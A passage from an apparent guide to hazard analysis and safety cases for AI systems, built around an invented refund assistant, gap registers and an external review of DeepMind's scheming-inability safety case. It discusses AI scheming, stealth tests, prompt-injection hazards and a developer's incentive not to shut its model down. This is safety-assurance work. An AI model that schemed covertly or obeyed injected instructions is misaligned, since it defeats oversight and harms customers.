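A hazard that neither team could have found has no effect on the calculation. But if the retailer asks accountants to make one list and security engineers to make the other, the lists may have little in common, and the estimate will then be too high. Overestimating is the better mistake, because the combined list will probably be longer and the team will keep looking.

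### How well it works on software

Researchers can test the method only where they already know the true number. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The eight documents, counting revised versions, had 15 to 29 known defects each, and six to eight people had inspected each one separately. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, the researchers estimated the number of defects from the overlap between their findings and compared the estimate with the true number.

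With two inspectors, the three steadiest formulas gave median estimates that were 36%, 45% and 52% too low. The one that was 45% too low makes the same assumptions as the calculation above. Another formula, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, came closer to the truth on average but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. With three inspectors, the same three formulas were still 28% to 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that the method needs at least four inspectors and a formula that allows for hard-to-find defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) had also found that software inspections violate the method's assumptions, which makes its estimates too low.

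If estimates from two inspectors are typically 45% too low, the retailer could correct for this by dividing its estimate of 100 by 0.55, which gives 182. Briand and colleagues tried a correction of this kind. It brought the median error close to zero, but it also made the estimates more variable, and they were often far off for individual documents.

A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking for hazards, but a low one is a poor reason to stop.

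It takes even less effort to ask the inspectors what share of the defects they think they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, but they still wanted a more objective basis for deciding whether to inspect a document again. Inspectors may be good at judging familiar kinds of documents, but it is more doubtful that people can judge a list of hazards as well.

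### Two workshops at a clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) applied capture–recapture to hazards in a London service where pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, held workshops on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group spent six hours using a health-care version of FMEA, and the other spent two hours using SWIFT, a structured brainstorming method that asks "what if" questions about each task.

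The FMEA group found 72 risks and the SWIFT group found 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT group's risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including recording a wrong dose. Yet nine of the ten participants believed their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

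Potts and colleagues estimated that 190 risks may exist, using a slight variation on the formula above and counting each partial match as half. The two lists together contain about 110, so about 80 would be missing. The estimate is rough, since the same formula gives about 150 if partial matches count in full and about 260 if they don't count at all.

Both groups also missed things the clinic already knew about. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The diagram that guided the workshops covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the method's structure, and it never reached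 the final list.

These shared blind spots make 190 too low. The workshops' different methods and lengths probably raise the estimate by reducing the overlap. With ten people at one clinic, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger. Using the same method does not guarantee similar lists either. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and identified few of the same risks.

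Most published analyses do not compare methods in this way. Of 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two. For AI, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers need to follow a systematic method to be highly certain they have missed no significant risk. That is reasonable, but both groups at the clinic followed a systematic method, and each missed most of what the other found.

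### The chance of a new kind of incident

Once a system is running, its operators can also learn from their record of what has gone wrong. Suppose the retailer has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by type, and 14 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

N₁ / N = 14 / 200 = 0.07,

or 7%, where N is the number of incidents and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

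Recorded incidents may reveal something about incidents that have never happened. *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) gives a plausible explanation using animal species. If a species has been seen several times, its share of the sample is a fair guide to how common it is. A species seen only once is probably one of a large group of rare species, most of which have not been seen yet. The more species that have been seen only once, the more unseen species there are likely to be.

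A related formula estimates how many new types will appear if observation continues for as long again. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with a naturalist named Corbet, who had trapped 118 species of butterfly once each, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. The formula alternately adds and subtracts these numbers:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

Another two years of trapping should therefore have produced about 75 new species.

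Both formulas assume that future observations come from the same source as past ones. The retailer's 7% would no longer apply if it replaced the assistant's model, started accepting a new form of payment or attracted cleverer fraudsters, which is when it would most want an estimate. The figure also depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they file everything under "fraud" or "error", no type will have occurred only once and the estimate will be zero. The 7% is also only the chance that the next incident will be of a new type, and doesn't measure how serious that incident would be. It could be a trivial glitch or the loss of 400,000 dollars.

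The record also contains only what somebody noticed, so customers who give up on a valid claim without complaining will not appear in it, however many there are.

Public databases hold more incidents than one retailer could collect, but they are even less like a random sample. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes. One research site supplied the largest share of its records, and several records may come from the same attack campaign or the same company. A Good–Turing estimate from such data would be closer to the chance that the next published incident is of a new kind than to the same chance for all incidents, published or not.

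Combining two databases for a capture–recapture estimate has a similar problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, which both collect incidents from news reports. Incidents that never made the news will probably be missing from both, so the estimate would be too low.

### Language models as a second team

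Few companies will pay two teams to do the same analysis, so they may want a language model to make the second list. Most research so far has examined the quality of a model's suggestions. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that 64% of the responses contained useful information. Siddique also cites a test of four models on a process-industry method, in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. In another study Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT proposed for STPA.

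These figures don't show how much the models missed. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) comes closer by giving models program files with a known number of security flaws. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw each, but only 44% in files that contained five. In files with nine flaws, the models typically found three or four, as if they had stopped early. The flaws they reported in the C files were real, so checking each one would not have revealed that the list was incomplete. Newer models may be less likely to stop early, and a flaw in a file is easier to define than a hazard in a business. Still, the result is a good reason to ask a model for more hazards several times before treating its list as complete.

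Models can also find risks that people miss. *Beyond Words* (2024) compared models with human experts on risk analysis. Some models identified valid risks that were missing from the reference list, while none of the experts did. The two models that added the most could look up information in outside documents. This result supports using a model as well as people. It does not support the paper's suggestion that some scenarios hide risks people cannot grasp, because it shows only that these experts missed some risks.

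How much this helps depends on whether the model and the people miss different hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards are missed by both (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, it adds nothing, and the figure is 20%.

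Siddique argues that the order of work can decide which of these is closer to the truth. An engineer who starts from a model's list tends to think in its categories and to spend time checking its entries instead of looking for others. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort. The remedy is for people to make their own list before seeing the model's.

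Capture–recapture also requires staff and the model to list hazards separately. If staff read the model's list before writing their own, the overlap reflects how much they copied. Using two models instead of two teams would not solve the problem, because the models' shared mistakes would again make the estimate too low.

A model that lists hazards can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applied STPA to an analysis tool built on a language model. It found, among other things, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its errors.

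### Estimates for deployed AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture or Good–Turing estimate of the hazards missing from a deployed AI system's list, although one may exist in a specialised field such as driving safety. So far, the evidence that these methods work comes from software documents, and the clinic is the closest example to a trial on a working service.

Some developers may already have suitable data from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual aim of this work as "coverage", a view of every way the system could cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that what red teams find depends on their members, their instructions and the number of rounds, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. A developer that hired four red teams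 and had them work independently could use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many weaknesses all four had missed.

The developer could publish that estimate without revealing any weaknesses. To judge it, readers would need to know how many problems each team found, how many teams found each problem, who was on the teams, and how similar two findings had to be to count as the same problem.

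## Recording the doubts in a safety case

A safety case has to explain, in steps that other people can check, why a system's controls together make it safe enough to use. Even a long list of hazards with a tested control for each one does not explain this. Someone can object to any step, and a good safety case records the objections along with the argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to write a safety case, using claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are statements about the system, its users or its setting. Evidence is the data that supports them, such as test results. Arguments are the steps from evidence to claims, or from smaller claims to larger ones.

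Suppose the retailer wants to claim that the refund assistant cannot cause large losses, meaning losses above the 50,000 dollars it can bear. Its safety case might run like this:

- **Main claim:** The refund assistant cannot cause large losses.
- **Argument:** A large loss would have to come from large refunds or from many small fraudulent ones, and the controls prevent both.
- **Claim about large refunds:** No refund above 100 dollars goes out without a person's decision. The evidence is that the cap held in 500 tests out of 500.
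- **Claim about small refunds:** Staff stop a fraud before it becomes expensive. The evidence is that the monitor flagged 850 of 1,000 attacks.

The safety case has to connect the cap and the monitor to the main claim, not just list them, and for small refunds that connection is missing. The claim is that staff stop attacks in time, but the test shows only that the monitor flags most of them. With nightly checks, staff could take 31 hours to stop an attack.

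In an invented example from Barrett and colleagues, an AI developer claims that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. It supports this with separate claims about monitoring for attacks, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. Those claims add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the safety case also has to claim that there are no waits between them.

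### Doubts that contradict a claim and doubts that weaken it

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion. One example is the earlier calculation that fraudsters could collect about $517,000 before anyone switched off refunds. If the calculation is right, the claim that the assistant cannot cause large losses is false, and the retailer has to change the system or make a weaker claim.

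Other defeaters remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For example, the 1,000 attacks in the monitor's test came from a public collection, so the result may not apply to new attacks. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. The cap held 500 times, but it limits each refund and not the total, so this result is no reason to believe that the total will stay small.

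The retailer might never suffer a large loss, perhaps because no fraudster notices the opportunity, but it has no grounds for claiming that it won't. Testing the monitor on newer attacks would strengthen the weak evidence, but another 500 tests of the cap would not strengthen the weak inference.

Safety engineers also use the term assurance deficit for missing knowledge that limits confidence in a claim. If the retailer has never checked whether staff read the monitor's warnings on Sundays, it has an assurance deficit, even if nobody has reason to think they don't.

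### The doubts that remain

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users first build the argument for safety, then look for defeaters and try to resolve them. They then record the residual doubts and decide whether they are small enough to accept.

Suppose the retailer responds to the 517,000-dollar calculation by adding an automatic pause, which stops refunds when the day's total runs 50,000 dollars above normal. The safety case is now much stronger, but doubts remain. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, classify defeaters as logical, evidence-based or contextual, and the same division works for what is left over here:

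- **Reasoning:** A fraud that took 40,000 dollars a day would never trigger the pause. Keeping each day's loss below 50,000 dollars does not keep the whole loss below it.
- **Evidence:** The pause worked 20 times out of 20 in a test system, but the live payment service may respond more slowly.
- **Context:** The retailer worked out the normal total in an ordinary month. After Christmas, honest refunds alone could trigger the pause, and staff might respond by switching it off.

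The retailer could reasonably accept the doubt about the payment service, because at 4,000 chats a day and 100 dollars a chat, a minute's delay would cost less than 300 dollars. The slow fraud is too serious to accept, because it would cost 280,000 dollars in a week. The retailer has to treat it as an unresolved defeater and add a limit that covers a longer period.

A manager might prefer one figure for confidence to a list of doubts. Barrett and colleagues tried to produce such a figure for a small fragment of a safety case with seven parts. If the parts are independent and the claim needs all of them, their probabilities multiply:

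0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

Each part therefore needs 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. With the same confidence in each part, an argument with 100 parts would reach about 50% (0.993¹⁰⁰). According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and use them to compare versions of an argument. In interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed such numbers negatively and only one viewed them positively.

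Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini, acting as a panel of experts, how likely eight published defeaters were to hold. The panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely, including the objection that a developer would have an incentive not to shut its model down. The answers barely changed over ten repetitions. But instances of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so this consistency is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

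A written doubt is less tidy than a percentage but easier to act on. A manager who reads that nobody has tested the pause on the live payment service knows to ask for that test.

### Defeater Cards

A doubt is only useful to later readers if they can understand it. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in published safety cases amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form, the Defeater Card, with a section for basic data, six questions and a space for comments. Here is how the retailer might fill one in for the doubt about Christmas.

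| Section | Fields | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | identifier, tag, type, version, date, status | RA-07; seasonal change; contextual; version 1; 2 November; open |
| What? | affected claim or evidence, description, source | "The pause stops any fraud that costs more than 50,000 dollars in a day"; honest refunds after Christmas will trigger the pause, and staff may switch it off; staff remember last January |
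| Why? | rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and impact | the claim is false whenever the pause is off; refunds will rise as they did last year; high |
| Who? | people and their expertise, automated tools | two refund staff and a programmer; no tools |
| When? | trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life | the return of unwanted gifts; yearly; in operation |
| Where? | component, operating context | automatic pause; days with far more than 4,000 chats |
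| How? | monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks | compare each day with the same day last year; worked on last year's records; no records for new products; a fraud could hide among honest refunds |
| Additional comments | notes | finance would prefer a fixed limit |

The source field shows whether a doubt came from a real incident or somebody imagined it. A later reader can use the assumptions to tell when the card needs a new version, for example if the retailer starts selling gift cards and refunds no longer follow last year's pattern. The reliability and validity field is for evidence that the remedy works, which people often forget once they have thought of a remedy. The team can also record disagreements among its members under limitations.

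A doubt's status can be open, mitigated or residual, and even a mitigated doubt may leave some risk. One published card covers a DNA circuit that must detect the order in which its inputs arrive. The card is marked "mitigated", but it still lists sensitivity to temperature and ageing chemicals among its residual risks.

The card's "Who?" section records who found the doubt and what they know, without their names if privacy requires it. Unlike a gap register, the card has no field for an owner, the person who must resolve the doubt, so a team could fill in every section and still have nobody working on the problem.

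Gohar and colleagues chose the fields by reviewing 46 papers and drawing 16 criteria from them. They then tried the cards on two safety cases, one for a small drone and one for the DNA circuit, and published 12 more cards covering seven systems. This shows that the designers can fill in the cards for very different technologies, but they left user studies to future work. Nobody has yet compared teams that use the cards with teams that don't, or reported a trial at an AI company.

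The drone's safety case had argued that combining several sensors would make it more reliable at detecting nearby aircraft. The drone card records that badly calibrated sensors can make the same errors, which the combination then amplifies. A list of sensors would have made this common-cause failure look like a strength. But the card labels the affected claim C3.2, while the paper's text labels it G1.2 and words it slightly differently. An auditor could match the two in a short paper, but would find this much harder in a safety case with hundreds of claims.

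Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its safety case look robust. A standard form may make this easier to do convincingly. They suggest outside reviewers as one remedy.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A 2025 Google DeepMind safety case addressed scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown too little of these abilities in tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, lists 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case.

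Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. The authors came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Bloomfield, who co-created Assurance 2.0, helped design and write the review. The team contacted DeepMind only to clarify the main claim beforehand and to invite comments on a draft.

The members began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. Many of the problems in the final report were already visible at this stage, at least when the team put everyone's notes together. They then worked through the argument in a more structured way:

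1. They examined what the safety case was for, what system it covered and what decision it supported.
2. They drew their own model of the system and worked out their own routes to severe harm, to compare with DeepMind's.
3. Two members took one branch of the argument each, checked every step for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work.
4. The team weighed how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
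5. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Some defeaters concern wording. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming. The safety case also does not define severe harm. Other defeaters concern evidence. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy in the paper.

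DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters. For example, it acknowledged that its comparisons with human performance rested on very few people, and that economic pressure might lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than it oversees staff. It said these doubts were important but that the safety case would hold for the near future.

The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable. They disagreed, because the company had neither estimated the size of the risk nor explained why it was acceptable. In their view, a safety case with unmitigated defeaters is incomplete, so nobody can yet assess the remaining risk, let alone accept it.

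Taken literally, that would prevent almost any safety case from succeeding, since some doubts always remain. The review's own recommendation is more practical, allowing a defeater to remain if someone has assessed the risk it leaves, told the people who need to know and obtained their acceptance. By that standard, DeepMind could have left some of its ten doubts open, but it needed to do more than list them.

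The verdict also depends on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, although the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, where a missing risk assessment is a much more serious fault than in a research paper. They also saw only what DeepMind had published, and the company may have done further analysis. They praised the safety case as unusually open about its weaknesses, which is partly why they could criticise it in such detail.

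### A published table of open doubts

A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), tried to apply the DeepMind argument to an imagined robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The paper includes a draft safety case and a table of 18 defeaters, with each one's target in the argument, status and severity. Six of them are paraphrased below.

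| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The argument assumed that oversight designed for people would work equally well for AI, which is faster and produces more | superseded by stricter controls | low |
| Four properties that the argument treats as jointly sufficient may share a way of failing | open, acknowledged | high |
| No standard practice exists for one of the controls, so nobody can check its targets against experience | acknowledged, unresolved | moderate |
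| The main claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000, and nobody has shown where it comes from | open | moderate |
| Long use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways that nobody can foresee | open | high; more evidence cannot settle it |
| If some teams may not use the agent, forbidden use may go unnoticed | open | moderate; monitoring might help |

Seventeen of the 18 defeaters are still open. Barrett and colleagues point out that an open defeater means the safety case needs more evidence or a better argument at that point, not that it will fail. The imaginary company had planned to deploy the agent. Because of the doubts, its decision became whether to invest in better controls and gather evidence for a later decision.

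The number of open doubts does not measure how safe the system is. Eleven of the 18 concern the argument inherited from DeepMind, which the team intends to drop because the new safety case relies mainly on controls. Dropping a weak argument is sensible, but it will shorten the table to seven entries without changing the agent or its controls.

The table also uses several labels for unsettled doubts, including "open", "open, acknowledged" and "addressed, unresolved", without defining the differences. The three statuses on a Defeater Card would be easier to track over time. The table lists no residual doubts that the company has assessed and accepted, because the team considered the safety case too immature for that step.

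Barrett and colleagues propose a separate list of things the decision-maker does not understand. For each item, the decision-maker records how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. The retailer's manager may have no idea how the monitor scores a chat, which may not matter if the test results are good. But if she doesn't know whether the monitor ever adds up the refunds, she is not ready to approve a claim about large losses. The researchers devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

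### Arguing for safety and arguing against it

Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, objects that arguing for a system's safety invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that something is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. An inquiry found this problem with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft. Better forms for recording doubts do not remove the problem, because the same people decide which doubts to record.

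Psychologists distinguish between reasoning that aims at an accurate answer and reasoning that aims at a particular one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worry that a developer writing a safety case for its own model will reason toward the answer it wants. The developer has spent a great deal on the model and wants to release it.

One response is to assign other people to argue against the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws. The DeepMind reviewers took this approach and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following a suggestion in Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*.

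This approach can find problems that the team writing a safety case has little reason to look for. DeepMind had 11 tests of whether the model understood its own situation. The reviewers found that nine of them depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, and concluded that the safety case had about three distinct tests. A team that wants to show a lack of ability may welcome 11 failures without checking how many are repeats.

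But challengers have a preferred answer too. The reviewers defined severe harm as more than a billion dollars in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. To rebut the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm, they cited two software accidents. In 2012 a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses of perhaps two billion dollars in the UK alone. On the reviewers' figures, Knight Capital's loss was less than half the billion-dollar threshold.

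The CrowdStrike example is sufficient on its own, so the objection to DeepMind's claim still stands despite the slip. The slip suggests, however, that a neutral party should judge the dispute. That would add work to an already slow process, since a single round of review took about four person-months.

Whoever judges a safety case also needs a record of both sides. Gohar and colleagues argue that a safety case should preserve the objections its writers rejected, along with their reasons. If DeepMind answered that Knight Capital's loss was too small to count, the record should keep both the example and the answer. The next reviewer could then check whether the answer is right and, if it is, avoid raising the same objection again.

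## What a gap register contains

A gap register assigns each known system-level gap an owner, which a Defeater Card lacks, and records a decision and a review date. No standard appears to define the term, so the form below combines elements of risk registers, hazard logs, security plans and Defeater Cards, and adds a field explaining why the existing controls miss the hazard.

| Field | What to write |
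|---|---|
| Hazard | One state of the system, worded narrowly enough that no control seems to cover half of it |
| Who could be harmed | Each group, including people outside the company, and roughly how badly |
| Why each control misses it | A reason for every control |
| Evidence and its age | What the team knows, how it found out and when, and what would make that out of date |
| Interim measure | What limits the harm for now, and what it leaves |
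| Owner | A named person with the power to change the system or stop it |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the risk, how much of it, on what grounds and until when, or "not accepted" |
| Reopening | The date and the events that force a new decision |
| Detection | How anyone would notice the harm |

The third field, which explains why each control misses the gap, takes the longest to fill in. A coverage matrix shows a gap only as an empty row. The work is tedious, but the reasons often point to a repair. For example, if a monitor misses a fraud because it checks each chat separately, the system also needs a way to assess the chats together.

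The owner of a gap needs the authority to change something, so a refund clerk who can report a fraud but may not pause refunds is only a contact. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, separates the two roles in its handbook on security weaknesses. Each weakness has a point of contact who sees that the work gets done, but the system's owner and a senior official are responsible for reducing the risk.

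Detection is difficult because many hazards in a gap register set off no alarm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for deciding whether an AI system may operate, treats the absence of warnings about an unmonitored hazard as an unresolved question, never as evidence of safety. If the retailer would learn of a harm only when a customer went to the newspapers, the team should record that.

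### Four similar documents

A gap register most closely resembles a risk register. Khoo and colleagues recommend controls for every risk in their risk register, at three levels: controls that an organisation must adopt, controls that it should adopt or adapt, and best practice for high-risk systems. This helps developers who want to know what to build. But a register that lists controls for every risk has no natural place for a hazard that none of those controls addresses.

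A hazard log lists hazards along with the safeguards against them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting one inside a system card, the document in which a developer describes an AI system to its users. In the paper's invented example, a health chatbot gives dangerous advice when people ask about celebrity wellness trends. Its developer gives the hazard an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, tightens two safeguards and publishes a new version of the card. This works well for a hazard somebody can fix, but if the developer decides to accept a hazard instead of fixing it, the proposed components don't include who accepted it or for how long.

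System cards usually also have a section on limitations. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider it perhaps the most useful part for companies that adopt a system, because those companies can then add their own safeguards. They also find that most published cards concentrate on the model and leave out the software around it. A statement that the model may misread a returns policy gives the retailer fair warning, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

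The US federal plan of action and milestones commits people to fixing weaknesses by set dates. NIST's glossary entry *Plan of Action and Milestones* defines it as a document that sets out tasks, the resources they need, and completion dates. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), teams have 15 days from discovery to deal with a critical weakness and 365 days for a low-risk one. Nobody may change the original deadline once the agency has reported it. If an item is late, its status becomes "Delayed", and the team has to justify the delay and give a new estimated completion date. A gap register should also keep the original deadline and require teams to justify delays, so that they can't postpone work unnoticed.

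However, CMS defines a weakness as something an attacker could exploit because of "a specific control deficiency". A plan built on that definition mostly records compliance gaps, so the retailer's small refunds could add up without appearing in the plan.

Federal practice is also changing. FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, guidance from the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, became reference material in June 2026, when new rules took effect. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to report quarterly on matters including the vulnerabilities they have accepted. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a preview of the new rules, advised agencies to use what providers report to maintain their own plans.

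### Four entries for the refund assistant

In this example, the retailer's team fills in its register in early October for the original refund assistant, which had six controls and no automatic pause. The example gives only job titles, but a real register would also give names.

**Small refunds that add up**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Refunds of 100 dollars or less add up faster than anyone checks the total |
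| Who could be harmed | The retailer, by up to 517,000 dollars in one attack; honest customers, if staff have to pause refunds |
| Why each control misses it | Refusal training and the input filter look for manipulation, and a plain lie about a parcel contains none. The output filter looks for private data. The cap and human approval deal with one refund at a time. The monitor reads one chat at a time and never adds up the payments |
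| Evidence and its age | A calculation of 1 October from the number of chats, the cap and staff hours; no test. Out of date if any of the three changes |
| Interim measure | Since 5 October staff check the running total every hour, with one person on call at night, and pause refunds if it is 15,000 dollars above normal. A fast fraud could still take about 48,000 dollars. A fraud that takes less than 15,000 dollars a day would not trigger a pause |
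| Owner | The manager, who can pause refunds and pay for an automatic limit |
| Acceptance | The finance director accepted the fast fraud until 30 November, because the retailer can bear a loss of 50,000 dollars. Nobody has accepted the slow one |
| Reopening | 30 November, or sooner if the cap or the number of chats changes or staff miss an hourly check |
| Detection | The hourly total for a fast fraud; for a slow one, a monthly comparison of refunds with returned goods |

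The $48,000 figure is based on a case where the total is just under the threshold at one check. Fraudsters then have an hour until the next check and another hour while staff switch off refunds, and they can take about $16,700 in each hour.

**Late monitoring**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant goes on obeying hidden instructions, or disclosing customers' details, for up to 31 hours before anyone stops it |
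| Who could be harmed | Customers whose details leak; the retailer |
| Why each control misses it | Refusal training and both filters act on single messages and raise no alarm when one gets through. The cap and human approval limit the size of a refund and not the length of an attack. The monitor looks for such attacks, but it runs at 2 a.m. and staff read its warnings at 8 a.m. |
| Evidence and its age | Timetable checked on 1 October. The hour that staff would need to switch the assistant off is a guess |
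| Interim measure | Since 5 October the monitor runs every hour and telephones the person on call, who has 30 minutes to respond. An attack could still last two and a half hours, enough for about 42,000 dollars in refunds or 420 disclosures |
| Owner | The head of IT, who can reschedule the monitor and switch the assistant off |
| Acceptance | The finance director accepted the loss of money until 30 November. The privacy officer has not accepted the disclosures and will decide by 14 October |
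| Reopening | Either date, a missed call, or a drill in which switching off takes more than an hour |
| Detection | A monthly drill with a planted attack; complaints from customers |

**A cap that nobody owns**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The refund cap changes, or stops fitting the shop's prices and currencies, without anyone deciding that it should |
| Who could be harmed | The retailer, if the cap is too high; customers who have to wait for approval, if it is too low |
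| Why each control misses it | The cap enforces whatever number it holds. Human approval starts above that number, so it moves with the cap. Refusal training, the filters and the monitor deal with messages and never check settings |
| Evidence and its age | Settings log read on 2 October: eleven people can change the cap, and the programmer who chose the figure left in May. The 500 tests of the cap date from March and used only dollars |
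| Interim measure | Since 5 October only two people can change the cap, and one of them checks it each morning. Refunds in other currencies go to staff |
| Owner | The manager, who has to appoint an owner for the cap |
| Acceptance | Not accepted; the manager must make the appointment by 16 October |
| Reopening | A new currency, a change to the cap or the administrator account, or the departure of the cap's owner |
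| Detection | A weekly comparison of payments above 100 dollars with the approval records |

**Wrongful refusals**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Customers with valid claims go without their refund |
| Who could be harmed | About 15 customers a day who cannot photograph damaged goods, some of them blind, at about 60 dollars each; an unknown number of others |
| Why each control misses it | All six controls restrain the assistant. None of them checks a refusal, and to the monitor a refused claim looks like any other chat |
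| Evidence and its age | On 2 October staff read 200 valid damage claims from September. In six of them the customer could not send a photograph. There is no evidence on other causes |
| Interim measure | Since 5 October the assistant passes these customers to staff. This does not help people who give up before they explain |
| Owner | The manager, who can change the returns policy |
| Acceptance | Not accepted. The retailer owes these customers the money, so the saving is not a ground for acceptance |
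| Reopening | 1 December, or any change to the returns policy or the model |
| Detection | Each week staff reread 100 refused claims chosen at random, and complaints go to a person instead of the assistant |

### An evasive version

A team that wanted its register to look reassuring might describe the first gap like this.

| Field | Evasive entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Refund volumes may occasionally exceed expectations |
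| Who could be harmed | The business |
| Why each control misses it | Six layers of control reduce this risk |
| Evidence and its age | All controls passed testing |
| Interim measure | Staff will monitor the situation closely |
| Owner | Refunds team |
| Acceptance | Management is aware |
| Reopening | Periodic review |
| Detection | Existing monitoring |

Every line of the entry could be true. The controls did pass their tests, but none of the tests covered the total. The third line does not answer the question in its field. The entry also omits the 517,000 dollars and the slow fraud, and it lists no one to contact.

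One way to catch this kind of writing is to check whether a line would still be true if the gap were ten times as large, as nearly all of these lines would be.

CMS gives a similar pair of examples in its handbook. For a system whose audit logs nobody regularly reads, CMS rejects the milestone "Ensure that audit logs are periodically reviewed" and approves four dated steps instead. Staff confirm that the policy requires the reviews, identify who is responsible, train people, and later check whether the reviews are happening.

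### Writing down what nobody knows

Suppose the retailer tests an updated assistant on 300 chats picked at random and finds no wrong decisions. Those 300 tests can't support an entry of "no failures" in the register for a system that handles 4,000 chats a day.

If the assistant gets a share p of chats wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

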